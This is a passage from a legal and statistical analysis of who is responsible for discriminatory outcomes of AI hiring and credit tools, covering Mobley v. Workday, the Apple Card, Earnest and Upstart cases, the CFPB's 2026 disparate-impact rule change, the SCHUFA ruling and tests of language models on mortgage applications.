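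Chang argues that publishers of open model weights fall outside the test, because an employer that downloads a model and runs it has delegated nothing to the publisher. Chang draws a comparison with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist had queried ChatGPT and recognised within about 90 minutes that its answer was false. On Chang's reading, the journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer, so OpenAI had not taken over anyone's decision.

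The exclusion therefore depends on who delegated what rather than on what caused the harm. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the racial gap varied greatly between open-weight models. An employer that deployed the model with the largest gap would carry all the liability under Chang's test, even though a different model would have removed most of the gap. The test also does not settle whether a provider that runs a closed model for a vendor is liable. Such a provider has a contract with the vendor but not with the employer, and it may not know that anyone is using its model for hiring.

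The law firm Seyfarth noted after the 2024 ruling that many employers would not describe their use of these tools as "delegation." Evidence of how much weight a tool's output carries in hiring decisions could settle this, but the answer might differ for every employer. If recruiters at one company reversed 2% of a tool's rejections and recruiters at another reversed 40%, the vendor would probably be the first company's agent but not the second's, even though it sold them the same software.

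Another objection is that liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. This is a fair reply, but a staffing agency usually knows whom it rejected and why, while a software vendor may know little about how its customers use a score.

Chang is less convincing about how widely others accept the theory. Chang counts Judge Lin, California's civil rights regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same view. But the regulators finished their rule after Lin's ruling, in wording that Chang says closely tracks hers, and Mobley's lawyers had an obvious reason to adopt a theory that had already worked.

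Chang's stronger argument is that the theory doesn't depend on the EEOC. The EEOC supported Mobley's agency argument in an April 2024 brief and withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. In between, the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Chang argues that neither change undermines the ruling because Lin relied on the statute's text, not the guidance.

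### The age collective and HiredScore

In February 2025 Mobley asked to bring the age claim as a collective action, which others can choose to join. Four more applicants over 40 supported the request. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the applicants said they had submitted over 3,000 applications through Workday's system and received some rejections within minutes or in the middle of the night.

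Lin granted preliminary certification on 16 May 2025. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California defines the collective as people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The quoted phrase covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the software then either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

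Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to its description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match. This feature extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She told the parties to work out which grades count as a recommendation.

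The order also addressed who might be responsible for a disparity. Workday argued that its tools' effects would vary from one employer to another, partly because employers' existing workforces differ. Lin replied that some variation is normal in large disparate impact cases. In her view, evidence about the whole group could show whether any disparity came mainly from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. She did not decide that question, because at this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations.

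Under the collective's definition, deciding who belongs requires determining whether the screening is attributable to Workday or to the employer. Applicants whom the software screened only on criteria chosen by the employer are excluded, because Workday's role is then like that of a spreadsheet the employer uses to apply its own criteria. To decide whether an applicant belongs, the parties would need to know whether the employer had a Workday AI feature on, whether that feature scored the application, and what happened to the score. Workday's lawyers accepted that the company could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match grade.

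Two months later Lin extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application matches a job, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. Chang reports that Lin rejected this argument and postponed deciding whether the scoring methods differed too much to treat together. Workday had until 20 August 2025 to list the customers that had enabled the features, according to PPC Land.

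Grouping the products by what they do makes sense for deciding who may sue together, but not for finding the source of a gap in outcomes. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight came from different companies, so a matched-pair test of one would provide no evidence about the other. If one had a gap of 6 points and the other had none, a pooled analysis with equal numbers of applicants from each would give a gap of 3 points for both.

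### What the plaintiffs could and could not obtain

By spring 2026 the plaintiffs were asking for Workday's own bias tests, including the code and results, and for the records of people who had applied for jobs with its customers. This data might have let them run the analyses described earlier. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarise the reasons: Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, not business, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Favro, in *AI Governance*, notes that Beeler still thought the tests had some value as evidence of disparate impact, though they weren't the best evidence.

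The plaintiffs had argued that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. They also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing an outside auditor its 2023 test data for Spotlight. Beeler answered the first point by citing an earlier case in which the raw data behind a statistical analysis was not privileged, but the lawyers' choices about what to compile and how to analyse it were. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, explains that Workday claimed privilege only over this selection, not over raw applicant data.

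In principle, the plaintiffs could have run their own analysis on the raw data, but Beeler also refused them Workday's customers' applicant data. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and under Workday's contracts, each customer owns its data. The contracts let Workday disclose data when the law requires it, but a customer can go to court to prevent this. Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand.

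This ruling seems to conflict with the 2025 order, in which Lin expected Workday to be able to look up the data it needed to notify members of the collective. The two can be reconciled, because being able to search a server is different from having a legal right to what is on it. But the distinction created a problem for the plaintiffs. They had already subpoenaed some of Workday's customers, and some of those customers had told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together.

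Employers can't count on that reply succeeding now. The law firm CDF Labor Law warns in *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) that the contract wording which protected Workday leaves employers exposed to subpoenas. Collecting data by subpoena is slow, and employers may record different details about applicants, which makes comparison harder.

Under the privilege ruling, the plaintiffs can't use Workday's tests, even if they found a gap. Workday can't easily use results showing no gap either, because relying on them in court would put the privilege at risk, according to Houston Harbaugh. The people deciding the case may therefore never see the most direct tests of the tools.

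A new matched-pair test could avoid both obstacles. If the court ordered Workday to run invented résumés that differed only in graduation year or name through Candidate Skills Match, the test would not require customers' data or reveal lawyers' choices. It would measure how the feature responds to those differences, but not the disparity among actual applicants.

Beeler did order Workday to produce some records about its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same AI tools. These included its EEO-1 reports, in which large employers count their staff by job category, race and sex, and documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Beeler considered the records relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. They are weak evidence of a disparity, since a count of employees doesn't show who applied and EEO-1 reports don't include age, but they can help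 show whether a company could have foreseen a problem. Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June.

### The ruling on California law

In March 2026 Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims under California law, as HR Dive reported. Many of the plaintiffs lived outside California and had applied for jobs elsewhere. They amended their complaint to say that Workday designed, trained and ran its AI tools from its California headquarters, which Workday did not dispute.

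On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the California claims to proceed. Workday had also argued that it couldn't be liable under the state's law if the employer wasn't. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, Lin disagreed because an agent that performs an employer's functions can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to win against Workday without first winning against each of its customers, but they still have to show that Workday's part of the system discriminated.

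The ruling also revived a disability claim. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software could infer health problems from employment gaps and medical leave. The alleged problem resembles the career-break penalty in the invented screener, and an investigator could test for it the same way, with pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap. Lin rejected two additions to the complaint because she hadn't given permission for them: a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring.

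In late March, Workday asked to appeal the ruling on age law immediately. According to a July 2026 entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused because an appeal in the middle of the case would not move the case forward.

### The plaintiffs' case for a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A class can include people who never signed up. The plaintiffs allege that Workday uses information about employers' existing staff to train its AI to recognise desirable applicants, which could reproduce any racial imbalance in those workforces. Workday denies this.

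If the plaintiffs are right, the employer's workforce supplies a pattern and the vendor's design turns it into a score, so the bias comes from the two together, much as with the staff profiles and the prompt in the invented screener. Workday could not then clear itself just by pointing out that the employers had hired those people. A good test would be to score the same applicants with the versions of the tool used by two employers with very different workforces. If the scores were the same, the allegation would look much weaker.

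The plaintiffs have some legal advantages. They don't have to prove intent, and Lin held in her 2025 order that they don't have to show every applicant was qualified, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. She quoted a Supreme Court remark that a biased test used on all applicants would clearly give them enough in common for a class action. One vendor's AI used by many employers is plausibly such a test.

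In January 2026, a week before the plaintiffs' class motion was originally due, their lawyers asked for six more months and blamed Workday for producing documents late. According to Law360, Lin wrote that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Some gaps in the plaintiffs' case may therefore come from their lawyers' late work rather than from Workday's contracts or its claim of privilege.

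### Workday's arguments of November 2026

Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by opposing the class actions and asking Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The filings present only Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them.

Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. It says that two companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch and trained them on different data, and that each customer turns the tools on and configures them. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was anyone's agent.

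Workday's argument is partly persuasive, because employers do differ in how much weight they give the tool's output, and a single answer for hundreds of them could be wrong for many. But choosing the settings doesn't give a customer control over the scoring. If Candidate Skills Match marked down older applicants under every setting, customers' choices would affect how many people it harmed but wouldn't be the source of the bias. Workday could support its argument by running the same matched pairs under several customers' settings and showing that the gap appears only under some of them.

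Both sides also rely on employers' freedom to configure the tools. Chang cites an employer's power to disable features and overrule results as proof that the vendor is under the employer's control, as an agent must be. Workday cites much the same power as proof that the employer never handed over the decision. Both agree that employers have this power, so the dispute is about how often employers use it.

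Workday made a broader version of this argument to Fortune (2025). It said its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and aren't trained to use or even identify traits such as race or age. Even if that is true, the tools could still have a disparate impact, for example by giving lower scores to people whose qualifications have older names.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age collective. This would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since membership requires having been scored. But a rejected applicant cannot tell whether a feature was on. The employer knows, and Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see this too. The evidence is therefore lacking partly because employers and Workday hold the records, though the plaintiffs still have to get them.

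Workday's criticism of the plaintiffs' expert is stronger. Workday says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age because the data from discovery contained no ages. A plaintiff in this kind of case must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. If the expert had no ages, the expert couldn't have shown even a disparity for the age claim.

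Graduation dates might substitute for missing ages, and Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use them this way when sending out notices. They are less reliable for statistics, because someone who finished a degree at 40 and applied at 45 would appear to be about 27. Like errors in estimating race, such errors would usually make a real gap between older and younger applicants look smaller.

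Even perfect data on age would not alone establish why older applicants had a lower rate of "strong" matches. The difference might reflect the jobs they applied for, which explained 5 points of the 9-point gap in the invented screener. An expert could adjust for that without access to the model, but deciding whether the remaining gap came from the vendor's algorithm or the employer's settings would be much harder without a rerun.

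### Why reports of rejection cannot show a difference

Workday's last argument concerns the plaintiffs' sworn statements about what happened to their applications. Of the employers they describe, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Workday says the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups, which implies that the features made no difference.

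The statements can't support that conclusion. In the invented screener, 3,160 of group B's 4,000 applicants fail. Suppose that switching off one feature would raise the group's pass rate from 21% to 27%, so that only 2,920 failed. If lawyers collected statements from rejected applicants with the feature on and with it off, every statement in both sets would describe a rejection, so the sets would look the same even though the feature had kept 240 people from passing.

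Calculating a rate requires a count of everyone who applied and everyone who succeeded. People who joined the lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them are a poor source for either count. Their statements also do not show how younger applicants fared at the same employers. Even in a random sample of older applicants, the effect might not be obvious. If a feature halved their chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, the share turned down would rise only from 92% to 96%.

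By the same reasoning, the plaintiffs can't use accounts of rejection, even thousands of consistent ones, to establish that older applicants did worse than younger ones. If they offer these accounts as proof that the AI was responsible, Workday's comparison is a fair reply, because applicants evidently also hear nothing from employers that don't use the AI. But the comparison is not evidence that the AI treated the age groups equally.

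An analyst could still use the 612 or so employers to make the on-and-off comparison described earlier, given counts of how many people in each age group applied and how many advanced. Those counts would come from the customer data that Beeler declined to make Workday produce. Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request for class actions and Workday's motion to dissolve the age collective on 9 March 2027.

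### Eightfold, Sirius XM and Intuit

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, two job seekers sued only the software's vendor. Eightfold's software rates how well candidates match a job, and recruiters review the results. The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law rather than under discrimination law. The federal act gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them.

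Chang suggests that Eightfold was a harder target for an agency claim because it recommends candidates instead of rejecting them. The choice of law also changes the evidence the plaintiffs need. They have to show what Eightfold compiled and whether it followed disclosure rules, and most of those records are Eightfold's. They don't need to show that any group did worse, so they could win without anyone learning whether the scores were biased. Chang's September 2026 account cites the complaint but no ruling.

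In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in federal court in Michigan in August 2025, Arshon Harper sued the employer but not iCIMS, the vendor of its screening software. Harper, who is Black, said Sirius XM had rejected him for about 150 technology jobs. He alleged that the software relied on details such as colleges and zip codes that can act as proxies for race. Like Mobley, he began with his own rejections, while the employer and vendor held the scores and the data on other applicants.

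Suing the employer avoids the argument about agency and may make applicant data easier to get, since the employer probably owns it. But the plaintiff still needs to find the cause. Even if Harper proved that his applications had received low scores, the court might require him to identify the specific practice behind any racial gap, and he would then have to show whether the vendor's software, Sirius XM's settings or its recruiters were responsible.

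In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint against both Intuit, a maker of financial software that used a hiring tool, and HireVue, the tool's vendor. They filed it with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit. When she sought a promotion, she had to do a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, then rejected her with feedback that included advice to practise active listening.

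HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. This dispute over which components were running should be one of the easiest to resolve, because the platform's settings for that date would show whether the assessment was on. If it was off, a person probably wrote the feedback. The refusal to provide captions would remain a separate matter between the employee and Intuit. The EEOC keeps such complaints confidential while it investigates them, so the public has seen the allegations and denials but not the settings.

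### The missing provider

None of these cases names the provider of a general model as a defendant or distinguishes it from the vendor. Workday, Eightfold and HireVue are accused as makers of finished hiring tools, and Sirius XM and Intuit as employers that used them. Lin's 2025 order describes what Candidate Skills Match does but doesn't mention whether it runs on another company's model.

In *Mobley*, the closest parallel to the split between provider and deployer is a division between vendors. The plaintiffs allege that a feature called the Workday Assessment Connector learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. They link the connector to pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday told the court, without offering evidence at that point, that the connector only gives employers access to other companies'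 AI. If so, any bias in those scores would have started with the other company, and the plaintiffs would have to show that Workday was responsible for passing the scores on.

The defendant in *Walters* was a general model's provider, but the journalist used ChatGPT directly, without a vendor in between, so the court had no reason to divide responsibility.

A vendor that wanted to blame its model provider would need evidence like the base-model swap in the invented screener, where switching to another company's model reduced the gap from 3.0 points to 0.6. To use that result in court, the vendor would probably have to disclose how it ran the test and admit that its own product had a gap.

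## Disputes over credit decisions

Someone turned down by a US lender starts with more evidence than Derek Mobley had. Federal law requires the lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and lenders must generally keep the application and related records for 25 months. Lenders also learn whether the people they approved repaid, so an investigator can compare a credit model's predictions with those results. Employers rarely have a comparable measure of whether a screener was right.

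Most lenders lack data on applicants' race because Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally bars them from asking for it. Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires lenders to record and report it. Small-business lenders are due to report similar data under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule with a compliance date of 1 January 2028. For credit cards, student loans and personal loans, an investigator usually has to estimate race.

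### Estimating race from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding estimates an applicant's race from census figures on the racial mix of people with the same surname, adjusted for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. If the neighbourhood's figures were reversed, it would be 25%.

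The method often mislabels Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. In the invented screener, random errors in group labels shrank the measured gap from nine points to about seven, but errors that depend on address can widen it. For example, a lender might approve 50% of applicants from a mostly Black neighbourhood and 70% from a mostly white one, regardless of race. It has 1,000 Black applicants, half from each neighbourhood, and 4,000 white applicants, all from the mostly white one. The true approval rates are 60% for Black applicants and 70% for white applicants. If the investigator labels everyone by neighbourhood, the measured rates become 50% and 70%, and the gap doubles to 20 points.

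An investigator can avoid fixed labels by counting the applicant in the first example as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one. But this method tends to miss differences between people with similar names and addresses. If every applicant had the same surname and neighbourhood, the estimated gap would be zero no matter how badly the lender treated one group.

These errors also affect attribution, because race estimates based partly on address are much better at detecting the effect of a component that scores neighbourhoods than the effect of one that reacts to first names. A mortgage lender can check the estimates against the race its applicants stated, but the errors may be different for credit card applicants. The estimates are too inaccurate to use for some groups, so the independent monitors of the lending company Upstart didn't test for gaps affecting American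 Indian or multiracial applicants.

### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar difference. New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

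The Department interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and answers from the companies, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. The Department's analysts used regression and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The Department found no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact.

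The Department also asked the bank, Goldman Sachs, to explain its decisions on the people who had complained. In every case the bank could identify lawful factors, such as debt, income or missed payments. A lender sees two different credit files even when a couple's shared finances make them look like a matched pair. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The card didn't allow a second user on an account, so each spouse had to apply alone.

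Apple had advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman set the credit policy and made the decisions. Apple supplied data for one side programme, in which Goldman reconsidered some applicants with little or no credit history. With the applicants' agreement, Goldman looked at their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods Apple had on file. The Department found no violations in the programme, which Goldman later ended because the data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

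The Department did criticise the companies' customer service. Staff couldn't explain the credit limits, and customers initially had to wait six months to appeal. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit.

The regression is good evidence that Goldman didn't treat women worse than men with similar files. It is weaker evidence about whether the choice of factors harmed women, because a regression that adjusts for credit history can't detect harm that results from using credit history. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that lawful factors such as credit history can carry past discrimination into current scores. The department didn't publish the size of any difference before or after adjustment, and it reported no search for a less discriminatory model.

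### What Massachusetts blamed at Earnest

The 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, a student lender, is much more specific about components. Earnest paid $2.5 million but denied breaking the law, so the Attorney General's account in the *Assurance of Discontinuance* consists of allegations that no court has tested.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, and people at the company chose its variables and weights. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant could lose points because of how other people from the same college had repaid. The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to lose points this way. The Education Department produced the figure, but Earnest decided to use it to score individuals.

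Until June 2023, Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Earnest applied it before assessing credit, so replacing the model wouldn't have helped these applicants, and an audit of only the people the model scored would have missed them.

Earnest's staff were another possible source of unequal treatment. Until 2018, its underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, such as by giving a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no established practice for recording these exceptions. The attorney general alleged that Earnest later designed a model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, staff preferences could have continued to affect applicants after the overrides stopped, much as the recruiters' old decisions might in the hypothetical screener.

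The reasons Earnest gave for refusals could be misleading. Employees picked reasons from a menu that sometimes left out variables the model used, including the cohort default rate. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. A program that generated reasons automatically sometimes failed, and an employee then had to explain the refusal without knowing why the model had refused the applicant. An investigator should therefore check refusal letters against the logged inputs and scores.

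The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or school rank as inputs and requires annual testing. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, settings and dates of use, and store each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. An investigator could use those records to rerun many decisions.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not publish the size of any gap or report a search for alternative models, so the cohort default rate's share of the gap is unknown. Because the variable had its own subscore, an analyst with the old files could easily have measured its share by neutralising it and recalculating everyone's total.

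### Separating Upstart's model from its banks

Upstart is a vendor whose model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what rate. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund raised concerns that Upstart's use of data on applicants' education could harm Black and Hispanic borrowers. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to lead an independent team of monitors. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the team's main tests.

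The monitors found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, their threshold for further investigation. Unlike the New York regulator, they didn't adjust for creditworthiness, because they wanted to know whether using the same lawful information differently would shrink the gap.

Either the vendor or the banks could have produced this gap. Upstart's *No-Action Letter Application* (2020) describes a single model trained on every loan made through its platform, but each bank adds its own lending criteria. To separate the model's effect from that of the banks' criteria, the monitors studied only people who would have qualified with at least one bank if Upstart's model had approved them. The gap remained, with or without Upstart's own adjustments to the model's output, so the monitors attributed it to the model. This method is simple and convincing, and it didn't require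 the banks to change anything.

They could not trace the gap to a particular input. They tested for close proxies, variables that help the model's predictions solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait, and found no evidence of any for race. But the test examined variables one at a time, while a model like Upstart's combines them internally.

Before the tests began, Upstart had also switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It then adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges. The monitors' results therefore don't settle whether the original concerns were justified.

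### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Under the usual approach to disparate impact, a lender can defend a model that serves a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would also serve it. The monitors searched for one by retraining Upstart's model with different combinations of variables and settings. They focused on two of the results:

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
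|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group tested to at least 0.90. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its revenue while costing the banks and investors money. The profit figures are rough because they depend on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are correct.

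The monitors thought a court would probably consider Model 2 good enough. The existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points, and they proposed accepting any alternative within that range. They also compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a fairer alternative. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The later result is weaker evidence than it appears because the monitors had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables. Upstart updated its model before they finished, so they never formally recommended Model 2.

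Upstart adopted most of the monitors' other recommendations but rejected this standard, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart preferred to compare the two models' errors directly on the same data, arguing that its banks and investors are very sensitive to accuracy.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. As with the invented screener, testing two versions on the same files cancels out much of the noise, so a difference of 4.8 points can be real even if each model's error is uncertain by 10 points. The monitors' range also depends on the number of test samples, which shouldn't affect how much accuracy a business can tolerate losing. The monitors calculated that with 15 samples instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just meet.

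But a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax points out that developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure of accuracy, so a fairer version will usually do slightly worse on it. A company that insists on equal accuracy may never adopt a fairer model. The parties could have avoided much of this dispute by agreeing beforehand how much extra default or lost profit was acceptable.

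Model 2 is also relevant to who could have prevented the gap. A bank could have changed its own criteria or stopped using Upstart, but only Upstart could have retrained the model that all the banks shared.

### The US rule on disparate impact in lending

The monitors' search for alternatives rested on disparate impact, a legal theory that federal regulators have since abandoned. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the theory, which it calls the "effects test", from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise such claims, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The test dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

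The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

If the CFPB's reading of ECOA is right, the law would no longer require a lender to look for alternatives when its model has a gap like the one in Upstart's. Searching for close proxies would matter more, because using one can be disparate treatment. That would favour complex models, in which proxies are harder to find.

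Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. Massachusetts could probably still bring much of its case against Earnest, because it alleged that using the cohort default rate was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law as well as a violation of ECOA.

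Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the plaintiffs in the first, including BLDS, a firm that belonged to the Upstart monitoring team. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may well win, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Lenders are subject to the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

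### When supplying a score counts as making the decision

European data protection law can treat the supplier of a credit score as the decision-maker, even if a bank sends the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payments. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret.

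In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

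The Court wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

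As in the argument over whether Workday is an employer's agent, the answer depends on how heavily the decision relies on the score, so it could differ from bank to bank. The ruling is useful to an investigator because the applicant can seek an explanation from the company that has the formula. It doesn't establish that the score is biased or make SCHUFA liable for discrimination. The Court had no reason to consider a general model's provider, which might be another step removed from the bank.

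### Testing language models on mortgage applications

The Apple Card, Earnest and Upstart disputes all involved models built for lending. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested general language models instead in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took 1,000 real applications from US mortgage data for 2022 and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked models from three developers whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

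The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. In the main test, they recommended approving white applicants with a credit score of 640 about 95% of the time, and otherwise identical Black applicants less than 80% of the time. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval.

Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates. A lender or vendor could add such an instruction without the provider's help. But relying on it would be risky, because similar instructions stopped working in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer. The models are also old. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer ones on tasks that included lending, they found no significant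 difference in results between Black and white names.

Bowen and colleagues tested models with a prompt they wrote, not in a lender's live system. A lender might leave race out of the prompt, use the model only to summarise documents, or apply a fixed debt limit before the file reaches the model.

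## Whose evidence settles which question

A general model that treats Black and white applicants differently in an experiment like Bowen and colleagues' might not do so at a particular bank. To find out, an investigator needs evidence from the companies involved, and whose evidence is most useful depends on the question. The table ranks each party's evidence for a system like the invented screener, assuming its base model is closed.

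| Question | Strongest evidence | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a gap occur? | Deployer | Vendor | Affected people | Provider |
| Did the tool cause it? | Vendor | Deployer | Affected people | Provider |
| Which component? | Vendor | Provider | Deployer | Affected people |
| Who could have foreseen it? | Vendor | Deployer | Provider | Affected people |
| Was there a fairer alternative? | Vendor | Provider | Deployer | Affected people |

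### What would change the ranking

Employers have the best evidence of a gap between groups because they know who applied, who passed and who got the job. A vendor has the scores but often not the outcomes, and a provider processes the text without learning what happened to the applicants. But if nobody recorded applicants' race or sex, only the applicants can report it, and surveying them may be more accurate than estimating race from surnames. The survey would have to include people who got jobs as well as people who didn't.

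The vendor has the best evidence on whether the tool caused the gap, because it can run matched pairs of applications through the whole system. The employer would have even better evidence if it hid some scores from recruiters at random, since that would also measure how recruiters react to the scores. Applicants can test a tool from outside with altered résumés, but testing 2,000 pairs would mean sending one employer 4,000 applications.

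The vendor can also help most in finding the responsible component, because it controls most of the components. An employer that builds its own tool on a model with published weights takes the vendor's place and hardly needs the provider. If the model is closed and the provider has retired the version in question, the provider can help most.

Foresight depends on what each company knew and when, so the best evidence of it is usually the company's own dated files. The vendor usually had the most warning, because it knew both the model and the use and heard from many customers. The case that a provider foresaw the harm is stronger if it advertised its model for recruitment or if its own tests had found a similar gap. An applicant's complaint can matter more than its low rank suggests, because from that date the employer can't claim that nobody had warned it.

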